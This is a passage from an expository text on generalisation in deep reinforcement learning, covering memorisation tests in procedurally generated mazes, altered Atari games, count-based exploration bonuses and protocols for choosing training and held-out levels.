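Each maze contains two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the highest possible return is 2.1. The agent loses 1 if it runs out of time after 200 steps, and 0.01 for bumping into a wall. The three kinds of maze are Basic, an empty 9-by-9 room; Blocks, a 13-by-13 room with eight obstacles; and Tunnel, a 13-by-13 room with internal walls that form corridors. A level seed determines the layout, and training and testing use separate pools of seeds.

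The agents learned with A3C, an algorithm in which several workers play at once and update one shared network. Four workers trained the network, while a fifth played the test levels with the latest weights and sent back no updates. This gave a test score at every stage of training. For each setting, the researchers ran 20 training jobs and reported the best by training return, so the test levels did not affect the selection.

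The best agents reached the maximum training return on all three kinds of maze, whether they trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, but their returns on new levels varied widely. In the Basic rooms, agents with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of the image, averaged −0.1 on new levels after training on 10 levels and 2.1 after training on 10,000. Agents with fully connected networks, which lack this built-in regularity, averaged −0.6 and 1.9. An agent with a training return of 2.1 could therefore do anything from fail to play perfectly on new levels, and even the empty room was hard for an agent that had seen only ten arrangements of objects.

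### Rewards that only memory can explain

Zhang and colleagues then made a version of the game in which an agent could do well in training only by memorising. On each training level, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p. The level seed determined the flips, so an object's reward had the same sign every time the agent returned to that level. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the test levels unchanged.

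At p = 0.5, the agent cannot tell from an object's type whether to collect it. It has to remember which objects were good on that particular level, and what it remembers cannot help on a new level. The table gives average returns in the Basic rooms for the three best agents with convolutional networks.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, test | Flipped at p = 0.5, training | Flipped at p = 0.5, test |
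|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised the rewards of 1,000 levels almost perfectly. With 10,000 levels, they began to run out of capacity, although a larger network raised the training return from 1.2 to 1.6. An agent evidently has enough capacity to memorise a single training level, or even a few hundred.

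This test measures how much a network and a training algorithm *can* memorise, not whether they will when there is something better to learn. With 1,000 levels and ordinary rewards, the same kind of network could have stored every level, yet it averaged 2.0 on new ones. Intermediate amounts of flipping had intermediate effects. At p = 0.2, agents trained on 1,000 levels averaged 2.0 in training and 1.1 on the test levels.

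### Why the usual noise did not expose the overfitted agents

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether sticky actions and random starts could have revealed these failures without a separate test set. They took agents trained without either and rescored them on their training levels with stickiness of 0.25, random starting positions, or both. In the Basic rooms, agents that did badly on the test levels still scored well under all three conditions, so these checks did not reveal their failure to generalise.

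Individual episodes suggest why. In one, a sticky action pushed an agent trained on ten Tunnel mazes one square off its route, but it corrected itself and collected both good objects. A3C agents choose their actions with some randomness during training, so this one had probably visited the squares beside its usual route many times. Zhang and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, which, unlike the Brute's stored sequences, still works after a small disturbance.

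Starting the same agent in a distant corner of the same maze did reveal memorisation. The agent stayed trapped there for all 200 steps, repeatedly bumping into walls, and finished with a score of −1.34. It got stuck in much the same way on an unseen maze. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes went straight from that corner to a good object and then the key.

Random starts also fail to detect memorisation when the agent has learned to navigate. Another agent trained on 1,000 levels with flipped rewards, so it had to memorise which objects to collect. It had also learned to navigate from seeing so many mazes, and could reach the objects it remembered from anywhere. Neither random starts nor sticky actions revealed that its choice of objects would be useless on a new level. These episodes were hand-picked as illustrations, but they agree with the average scores.

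Increasing the stickiness did not make the test better at separating agents that generalise well from those that generalise poorly. In the main version, the environment repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, whether or not it was executed. At a stickiness of 0.99, this is effectively a one-step delay, and some agents still reached nearly the full return. In a stricter version, the environment repeats the action last *executed*, and a stickiness of 0.99 leaves every agent standing still. In both versions, as stickiness rose, scores fell in almost the same way for agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 10,000.

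Sticky actions can also lower the score of an agent that generalises. In one episode, the agent trained on 10,000 levels lost a point because a repeated move took it into a harmful object. A small drop in score under sticky actions is therefore weak evidence either for or against memorisation.

### A fixed sequence instead of a fixed level

Atari games change as the player advances, so a fixed environment can include many different scenes. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, which is closer to this situation than training on one maze. The agents learned with PPO on the easier of Procgen's two difficulty settings. The sequence had no last level in principle, but the agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game.

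OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the games, reports on agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. It describes their competence on the early levels as "an illusion of meaningful progress", because their returns collapsed in most games when the test drew the levels at random.

Return can fall much more than the success rate per level, because each return covers a run of levels. Suppose an agent completes 90% of familiar levels and 30% of new ones. If each episode ends at the first failure, the agent completes on average 0.9/0.1 = 9 familiar levels per episode but only 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 new ones. Its success rate per level falls by a factor of three, but its return falls by a factor of 21. A tester who uses this design should therefore report success per level as well.

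The agents in the experiment also trained on very few levels, about 20 at most, in a fixed order, and the same researchers found strong overfitting even with far more levels. Shuffling only the levels the agent has already seen would separate the effect of the fixed order from that of the small training set. If the agent still does well, it has memorised the levels rather than their order.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that sticky actions address memorisation only superficially, because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical states. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for neural networks. Sticky actions were enough, however, to expose memorisation by the Brute.

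### What happens when an Atari game gets easier

Atari games don't come with a level generator, but researchers can alter the games themselves. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that does this by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. The tool came with 50 variations on 16 games. Blüml and colleagues expanded it to more than 224 variations and used it in 2025 to test a range of agents.

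Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent does worse on a harder game, the extra difficulty may be the reason, but added difficulty can't explain a lower score on a simpler game. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of continuous play. Blüml and colleagues tested them without further training on 32 variations of 17 games. They used sticky actions and up to 30 no-ops throughout, so the agents' high scores on the original games had already passed the usual checks.

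For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The table shows some of the scores, with the original game before the variation. Agents' scores are averages of the middle half of their results, which limits the effect of unusually good or bad episodes. IMPALA is a learning method designed for training on many machines at once.

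| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
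| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

Blüml and colleagues summarise each result as a performance change. Write M for an agent's score and R for the score of random play. Then

PC = [(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

In Pong, random play scored −20.6 in both versions. PPO scored 38.6 points above that in the original and 5.6 above it in the altered game, so its performance change is (5.6 − 38.6)/38.6 = −85%. A value of −100% means the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. The calculation uses a separate random score for the altered game because an alteration can change how easy points are to get. In one altered version of Asterix, random play scored 2,063, compared with 219 in the original.

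Every learning algorithm tested lost performance overall on the altered games. IMPALA held up best, and its average was still above the human-expert level, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people played. People improved in 13 of the 15 and got worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

These drops do not all have the same cause. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can closely estimate the ball's height from the paddle's position. The collapse in score when the opponent stops moving fits earlier evidence that agents use the paddle as a cue. Such an agent responds to the screen rather than replaying a stored series of moves, but it relies on a peculiarity of its training environment. Visual cues can also be very specific. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were turned red, but it scored 413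 when the blocks were turned red.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise the fighting. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but also removes the points those agents had learned to collect. A score of 0 in this version is good evidence that an agent did not learn the intended task, but poor evidence that it memorised a level, since an agent that had learned to punch monkeys in any layout would also score 0.

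The percentages make the comparison with people look more one-sided than it is. The human players all played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of their improvement and fatigue for some of their decline. They were also beginners, with much more room to improve than the agents. In altered Pong, they averaged −12, hardly better than PPO's −15. The human results are still useful for their original purpose of checking that most of these variations had not made the games harder.

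The results also do not show how often an arbitrary change breaks an agent. For the human study, the researchers picked variations on which most agents had done worse. Across all 32 variations, PPO's raw score rose in six. Drops were still common, and some were extreme. After a change of colours in River Raid, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the random-play score of 1,476.

Agents that received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed. Better vision would therefore fix only some of the failures.

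In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended these tests by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. Their versions allow changes that cannot be made by editing the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 unaltered games, with three training runs each, and found that performance also fell across this wider range of changes and rarely improved. A run of 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so it is now practical to train a comparison agent on the altered game. If that agent succeeds where the original failed, the altered game is learnable and the original agent failed because of what it had learned.

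### Checks for a score from one fixed environment

A tester who has access to the agent can run the following checks, listed roughly in order of effort. All but the last leave the agent's weights unchanged. If a generator of new levels is available, it makes sense to start with check 6 and use the others to explain a failure. Each changed version of the environment needs its own score for random play, and preferably one for an agent trained on that version.

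1. **List what varied while the agent earned its score.** This covers the starting state, chance events and the layout. If nothing varied, a stored series of actions could have earned the score. The list reveals what the agent could have got away with, but not what it learned.

2. **Record the actions from a good episode and play them back blindly.** If the score is the same, the environment rewards open-loop replay. The agent may still have been watching the screen, as DQN evidently was in deterministic Atari games. If the playback fails, that one series of actions can't explain a consistently high score, but recognising the level and recalling what to do there still can.

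3. **Turn on sticky actions, with a stickiness of 0.25.** A fall to the level of random play suggests a policy like the Brute's. This check misses neural networks that have memorised a level and can recover from small disturbances. It can also take points from a good agent in places where one late move is costly.

4. **Start the agent in distant parts of the same level.** This detects an agent that knows one route and little else. It misses an agent that can get around the level but has memorised where to go, like the one that trained on 1,000 mazes with flipped rewards. A few no-ops are a poor substitute, because they may leave the starting state almost unchanged.

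5. **Alter one feature at a time.** Start with colours that shouldn't matter, then simplify the task. A large drop points to the feature the agent depends on, but the tester has to check that the change hasn't removed a source of points or made the game harder. Cues that nobody thought to alter go undetected. Blüml and colleagues also warn that agents may come to overfit to a popular set of variations, so it helps to keep some unpublished.

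6. **Test on unseen levels from the same generator.** This is the most direct check for memorised levels, and Zhang and colleagues recommend separate test levels even when the environment is noisy. It misses dependence on anything that all the generator's levels share. Where there is no generator, the tester can hold out whole situations. For an agent that manages a communications network, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests holding out link failures and days of heavy traffic as well as random seeds.

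7. **Retrain the method on levels with flipped rewards.** A high training return shows that the method can memorise that many levels, so a high return on the same number of ordinary levels is not enough to rule out memorisation. It can't establish whether the original agent did memorise them, which takes a test on unseen levels.

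## Why the better learning method can change with the setting

When researchers train agents from scratch with several learning methods, the best method can depend on whether the level changes between episodes. The best-studied cases concern exploration, which is how an agent first finds good behaviour.

In many mazes the only reward is at the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal has earned 0 in every episode, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers call such a reward sparse. An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. During training, the agent maximises

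r(s, a) + α · b(s),

where r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, b is the bonus, and α sets the bonus's weight. The final score should include only r.

### Two ways to count visits

The global and episodic bonuses that Henaff and colleagues compared differ in which visits they count:

b_global(s) = 1/√N(ψ(s))

b_episodic(s) = 1 if N_e(ψ(s)) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

N counts visits over all of training, and N_e counts those in the current episode. The function ψ picks out the feature of the state to count, such as the agent's coordinates. Counting whole states would be useless in most games because few states occur twice.

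Suppose an agent steps on a square for the first time in this episode and the 10,000th time in training. The global bonus is 0.01 and the episodic bonus is 1. If the agent steps off the square and back on, the global bonus hardly changes, while the episodic bonus drops to 0.

Other bonuses replace exact counts with neural networks. Random network distillation (RND), a global bonus, uses two. One has fixed random weights. The other learns to predict the first one's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is its squared error, which is small for familiar kinds of state and large for unfamiliar ones.

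RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, favours actions that change the agent's surroundings. Its bonus is

‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_e(s_{t+1}),

where φ(s) is a learned summary of the state as a list of numbers. The summary comes from training networks to predict the agent's action from two successive states, and the next summary from the current one. This gives φ no incentive to record things the agent cannot influence. Dividing by the episodic count discourages the agent from going back and forth between two very different states.

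E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses) extends episodic counting to states that never repeat exactly. Its bonus is

φ(s_t)ᵀ [Σ φ(s_i)φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ φ(s_t),

where the sum runs over the earlier states in the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when the current summary differs from the earlier ones. If every state had a coordinate of its own in φ, the bonus after n earlier visits would be 1/(n + λ). With λ = 0.1, that is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third.

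### One obstructed maze and many

In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) compared their bonus with three others in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the grid. The other bonuses were global state counts, RND, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards transitions that a learned model predicts badly. They trained every agent with IMPALA and used IMPALA without a bonus as the baseline.

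One task, ObstructedMaze2Dlh, requires the agent to find a key inside a box. State counts, RND and plain IMPALA all failed when each episode had a new maze, but all three succeeded when the maze and the positions of its objects stayed the same.

Plain IMPALA's success is the most surprising because it had no exploration bonus. Random moves must have reached the goal at least occasionally. An agent in a fixed maze can then repeat the moves that worked, but one success is much less useful in a randomised environment because the next maze needs different moves. A researcher who tested only the fixed maze might have concluded that the task needed no exploration bonus.

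Raileanu and Rocktäschel also removed the ordinary reward to see how far each bonus alone would lead an agent through a chain of ten rooms. They trained the agents for 50 million frames, with 200 steps per episode. The table shows the furthest room the agents reached.

| Bonus | One fixed maze | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| State counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
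| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

The top three methods perform about equally in the fixed maze, but RIDE is far ahead when the maze changes. The figures come from maps of where the agents went, so they do not show how often an agent reached a given point. But since there was no goal reward to find by chance, the drop in the other methods' performance must come from exploration itself.

This is partly because some bonuses fade. On a harder task with twelve rooms, the bonuses from state counts, RND and ICM fell to very low values early in training, while RIDE's was still higher after 100 million frames. Some bonuses are also barely larger for useful actions than for others. On a seven-room task with changing mazes, RIDE's average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door and 0.007 for turning on the spot, while RND's averages for the same actions were 0.0032 and 0.0031.

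RND and ICM still solved that seven-room task, so changing the maze does not always make a global bonus fail. RIDE's advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

### From one map to an unlimited supply

RIDE differs from global state counts both in what it rewards and in its use of an episodic count, so those results can't show which difference matters. Henaff and colleagues tested the counts separately by giving IMPALA agents either a global or an episodic count bonus and varying the number of maps. In their main task, MultiRoom, the agent must cross rooms with lava walls, and touching a wall ends the episode. Agents without a bonus scored close to 0 on every task in the table. The number after each ± sign is the spread across the five training runs.

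| Task | Number of maps | Feature counted | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Position | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Position | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Position | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Position | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Position | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| Corridors | 1 | Position | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.68 |
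| KeyRoom | Unlimited | Message | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Message | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.49 |

The score with the global bonus falls to almost nothing with only ten maps, although an agent could easily revisit each map thousands of times in 50 million steps. The episodic bonus shows no clear trend as the number of maps grows.

In Corridors, the single-map task with dead ends, results with the episodic bonus varied very widely from run to run, so 0.10 is not a typical result.

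Two variants of MultiRoom gave similar results. With monsters in the rooms, the global bonus fell from 0.99 on one map to 0.00 on unlimited maps, while the episodic bonus barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. With locked doors, the global bonus fell from 0.72 to −0.23, and the episodic bonus went from 0.95 to 0.93. The episodic bonus already had the higher average on a single locked-door map, so randomising the maps only widened its lead.

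### Why a global bonus runs out in the wrong place

For example, the goal may have been on the right-hand side of every map so far, while the agent has visited the top-left corner so often that the global bonus there has almost gone. If the next map has the goal in that corner, the agent has little reason to go there, because the count treats the corner as the same place on every map. An episodic bonus, by contrast, returns to full strength in each new episode.

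The opposite problem arises on a single map with many dead ends. Suppose ten corridors lead away from the start, each 20 steps long, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Only one corridor has a reward at the end. An episodic bonus totals 20 in any of them, so the agent can settle on a wrong corridor and go down it in every episode. With a global bonus, the hundredth trip down the same corridor earns only 20 × 0.1 = 2, compared with 20 for a corridor the agent has never entered. The agent therefore tries other corridors until it finds the reward.

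Henaff and colleagues turn these examples into a general account. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. For a level c and a value z of the counted feature, they define

V*_{ψ,c}(z) = the lowest V*(s) among the reachable states s in level c with ψ(s) = z.

A feature's value is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of any state with that feature, so when a feature has a high value, every state with it is good to be in. If feature values are much the same on every level, a global bonus should work, because the agent tries one part of the feature space after another and any valuable part it finds is valuable on every level. If feature values change a lot between levels, the agent may exhaust the bonus for a feature before meeting the levels where that feature matters. An episodic bonus avoids this by encouraging the agent to cover the whole feature space in every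 episode, but an episode may be too short for that.

According to this account, a global bonus could succeed on unlimited maps if it counted the right feature. The last two rows of the table show results from a test of this. Both games display short messages, such as "The door opens!", and the researchers counted these messages instead of positions. A position next to the goal on one map may be far from it on another, but an opening door is a sign of progress on any map. On unlimited MultiRoom maps, the global bonus's score rose from 0.00 to 0.99. This reversed the order of the two methods, even though the maps still differed in every episode.

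The researchers measured how alike the levels were by taking the average cosine similarity of V*_{ψ,c} between two randomly drawn levels. A similarity of 1 means the values have the same pattern on both levels. On unlimited MultiRoom maps, the average was 0.198 for positions and 0.951 for messages. In KeyRoom, where the agent needs a key to reach the exit, it was 0.991 for messages.

They also report similarities of 1.000, 0.465, 0.358 and 0.278 for position counts with one, three, five and ten maps. These fall along with the global bonus's scores, which looks like further support, but they add almost no information beyond the number of maps. With n equally likely maps, two random draws give the same map with probability 1/n, and the similarity is then exactly 1. If different maps have an average similarity of 0.198, the overall average is

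1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 0.198,

which gives exactly the reported figures for three, five and ten maps.

The switch from positions to messages is better evidence, because the supply of maps stayed the same. But this test is also imperfect, because KeyRoom has only about a dozen different messages, which leaves far less to explore than a grid of positions, and some of the messages nearly indicate progress directly. A hand-picked feature can make exploration easier for reasons other than its similarity across levels. Neither bonus solved KeyRoom when it counted positions.

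The number of levels is therefore not enough information for comparing methods. On randomised levels of MultiRoom, count-based exploration fails when the bonus counts positions but not when it counts messages, so anyone reporting such a comparison has to state what the bonus counts.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Habitat

Counting positions or messages requires knowledge of the game that a tester may not have, so Henaff and colleagues also compared bonuses computed from images in two very different environments.

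Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game famous for its rare rewards, and its layout is the same in every episode. RND did well in this game and E3B did badly. Habitat is a photorealistic simulator of building interiors, and each episode can take place in a different building. E3B did well in Habitat, and the global bonuses RND and ICM did badly. The small games showed the same pattern.

The Habitat agents' only task was to explore. They trained for 225 million steps, and their score was the share of the floor area that came into view during an episode. The researchers measured this score over 100 episodes in buildings the agents had not trained in. A low score could therefore mean that an agent never learned to explore or that it learned to explore only the training buildings.

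The comparison between Montezuma's Revenge and Habitat is also much less controlled than the MultiRoom experiment. The two environments differ in graphics, actions and measure of success as well as in whether the level changes, and each result comes from three training runs. On its own, the comparison would be weak evidence about randomisation, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to grid worlds and exact counts.

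### Combining the bonuses

If a tester can't predict which bonus will suit an environment, using both is an obvious idea. Henaff and colleagues multiplied them:

b_combined(s) = b_episodic(s) × b_global(s).

The agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to a state in an episode, and the bonus shrinks the more often the agent has visited that state over all of training. In the corridor example, the episodic part is 1 at every step of any corridor, so the global part is what steers the agent away from corridors it has visited often. When the agent starts in different places on changing maps, the global part shrinks at about the same rate everywhere, so the episodic part guides the agent instead.

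With position counts, the combined bonus scored 0.83 on unlimited MultiRoom maps and 0.91 in Corridors, so it did well in both settings where one of the separate bonuses had failed. With message counts, it scored 0.99 in KeyRoom and 0.97 in MultiRoom. With images, it nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Habitat it did better than the global bonus and worse than E3B.

On 16 MiniHack tasks, which come from the same family as MultiRoom, multiplying E3B's episodic bonus by RND's global bonus clearly improved on E3B alone, while adding the two gave no meaningful improvement. This is likely because the global bonus shrinks during training and the episodic one doesn't, so the episodic bonus soon makes up most of the sum. When the two are multiplied, even a very small global bonus still affects which states get a larger combined bonus.

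Later results are less favourable to multiplying bonuses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined two, three or four bonuses on eight MiniGrid and eight Procgen tasks by adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest, or cycling through them one step at a time. Cycling was the most reliable. Multiplying did relatively badly in MiniGrid but was strong in the Procgen games Chaser and Miner. One weakness of multiplying is that a single bonus near zero can bring the whole product close to zero. This result does not directly contradict the earlier one, since most of these combinations were not simply one global bonus times one episodic bonus.

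Studies agree more that global novelty has some use on changing levels. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, 2025) trained agents on eight hard MiniGrid tasks with changing levels. RND alone was almost useless. NovelD, which rewards increases in RND's error only on the first visit to a state in an episode, did well. An episodic count without the RND part lagged significantly behind NovelD. Their own purely episodic method, ETD, did better still. It estimates how many steps the agent would need to go from each earlier state of the episode to the current one, and uses the smallest estimate as the bonus. On the hardest task, ETD learned with about half as much experience as NovelD.

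The rankings of methods are unsettled. For example, Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies RND by an episodic measure of novelty, did poorly in the MiniGrid experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who suspect that its episodic part suits Atari better. But it was part of the best combination on 12 of the 16 tasks that Yuan and colleagues studied.

NGU also did best on Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, when *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration objectives. The agents first explored for 5 million steps without the game's reward and learned a model that predicts the effects of their actions. They then trained a new policy with the reward for 500,000 steps. The NGU agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, so exploring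 first reduced the steps with a reward but increased the total, to 5.5 million.

No objective was best everywhere in that study. The methods' ranking on a set of simulated robot-control tasks did not carry over to Craftax, where a simple bonus for prediction errors did very well. An explicit bonus may not be necessary. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise the best result of several hypothetical attempts, which gives them a reason to keep trying different actions. Without any bonus, their method was competitive on Craftax with a carefully tuned version of PPO that rewards randomness.

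### Other changes that reorder the methods

Small differences in what the agent observes can matter as much as whether the map changes. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the observations in MiniGrid, so that no two were identical. Every state then counted as a first visit, which made NovelD's episodic count meaningless, and NovelD failed completely despite having been among the best methods. E3B, which compares states by similarity, still worked reasonably well.

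A method can also become less effective when the agent receives images. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards based on state counts gave the best exploration in MiniGrid when the agent received a simple description of the grid. These rewards did much worse when it received images, while a simple reward for randomness in the agent's actions was less affected.

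The agent's memory and the task's reward can also affect how much a bonus helps. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it must find the path by trial and error and remember it within the episode. The table gives success rates for two kinds of memory network, averaged over ten training runs.

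| Memory network | Reward only at the end: no bonus | Reward only at the end: E3B | Reward for progress: no bonus | Reward for progress: E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

With a reward only at the end and no bonus, the two networks score equally poorly. Adding the E3B bonus produces a large difference between them, because only an agent that can remember the path benefits from having explored it. When the reward already guides the agent along the path, the same bonus lowers both scores. A researcher could conclude that E3B helps a great deal, hardly helps, or does harm, depending on which two columns and which network the experiment included.

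A fair comparison therefore matches the observations, rewards and levels that the final agent will face. It also tunes each method separately in each setting, because a bonus weight that suits one fixed map may be far too large or too small for changing maps. Without separate tuning, the ranking of the methods may reverse only because the hyperparameters favour one method in one environment.

### When a score of zero says nothing about generalisation

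An agent that fails in a randomised environment may never have learned to solve any level, as happened with the global bonus on unlimited MultiRoom maps. In that case, it has no successful behaviour that could be tested on a new map.

The training return is therefore the first thing to check. It helps to record the share of training episodes in which the agent earned any ordinary reward, leaving out the bonus, because a large bonus can make the training curve rise while the agent gets no closer to the goal. If that share stays near zero, the experiment has not yet tested generalisation. Poor exploration is a likely cause, though the network may also be too small or the algorithm unsuited to the task.

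Agents trained with the episodic bonus scored 0.98 with five maps, but they saw those maps repeatedly, so the score shows that they found the goal, not whether they had memorised the route. They scored 0.87 with unlimited maps, which is evidence that they generalised to new maps from the same generator, because they almost never saw a map twice.

Exploration can still affect generalisation after an agent has learned to solve its training levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four training levels. Each level has its own background colour and starts the agent at a different end of a cross, with the goal in the centre. An agent that sees only the best route on each level can learn to choose its direction from the colour, which works perfectly in training but fails on a level with a new colour. If the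 agent also visits the other ends of the cross on every level, it sees each colour paired with all four correct directions, so colour no longer predicts which way to go.

In an experiment with DQN in a maze of four rooms, adding a small number of random moves to the experience the agent learned from hardly changed its training score but slightly raised its score on unseen levels. The extra experience also made the agent's value estimates less accurate, which should work against generalisation. The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, then lets the agent learn the task from wherever it ends up. This covered more of each level while keeping the estimates accurate, and it raised the score on unseen levels further. Two methods that tie on the training levels can therefore differ on new ones because one of them explored more widely.

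## Choosing how many levels to train on and which to hold out

A generator can supply more levels than any agent could practise on, so the tester has to decide how many to use for training and which to hold out. Some environments let researchers set individual features, such as friction or colour. In others, researchers can choose only the level seed, and Kirk and colleagues argue that tests in these environments differ meaningfully only in the number of training levels. They use that number to distinguish three protocols.

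### Three protocols

In the single-level protocol, the agent trains on one level and is then tested on levels from the whole generator. One maze gives little evidence about which of its features will recur in others, so success depends largely on assumptions built into the network or training method. Kirk and colleagues knew of no purely seed-driven benchmark that used this protocol when they wrote their survey, probably because the protocol is so hard.

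*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) later used the protocol to study failure. It tries to predict from an agent's network weights how well the agent will generalise, so it needs examples of both good and bad generalisers. Each MiniGrid agent in the study trained on one level for 2 million steps and was scored on 1,000 unseen levels. The scores varied widely, and some were zero. Training each agent on several levels would have bunched the scores around the average.

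The small-set protocol trains the agent on few enough levels that it could do well on them but badly on others. It measures how much general skill a method learns from a given number of levels. Kirk and colleagues call this context efficiency, by analogy with sample efficiency, which concerns the number of training steps. The small-set protocol is the most informative one for comparing how well methods generalise, and the natural choice when new levels are expensive, for example when each is a scan of a real building.

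In the full-distribution protocol, the agent trains on all the levels the generator can produce except those from some held-out seeds, and is tested on those. Researchers commonly use MiniGrid and MiniHack this way. Kirk and colleagues consider this a test of generalisation only "in a weak sense", because it checks for little beyond memorisation. An agent that meets a new level in almost every episode can hardly memorise them, and its training return already measures how well it performs on unfamiliar levels. A high test score therefore shows that the method can learn despite the variation, but not that it could have learned the same skill from 200 levels.

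They nevertheless want the full-distribution protocol to be the standard for all reinforcement learning, including research that isn't about generalisation. Conditions vary in most real uses, so testing on varied levels matches more of those uses than testing on the training environment does. It also takes little extra work where a generator exists, since the tester only has to reserve some seeds. This is a minimum standard, and anyone claiming that one method generalises *better* than another still needs the small-set protocol.

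### From one Zelda level to four

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* shows how badly training on a single level can go. One of its games is a simple version of the dungeons in *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed. The game has five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, and a level generator with adjustable difficulty. For each choice of training levels, the researchers trained four agents for 60 million steps, then tested them on the human-designed levels and on two fixed sets of 30 generated levels.

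| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 4 | Generated, medium difficulty | Generated, full difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 5.93 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 4.40 | 6.87 |

The two kinds of single-level agent faced 12 unfamiliar tests between them, including the other human-designed levels. They scored below random play on seven, because the habits they had learned hurt their performance elsewhere.

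Training on four human-designed levels seems to help more than the researchers suggest when they call the improvement marginal. On generated levels of full difficulty, agents that trained on a new full-difficulty level in every episode scored 3.56. After the same number of steps, agents trained on the four levels had closed about two-thirds of the gap between random play and that score. They still scored three to four times as high on those four levels as on any new ones.

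### Thousands of levels in CoinRun

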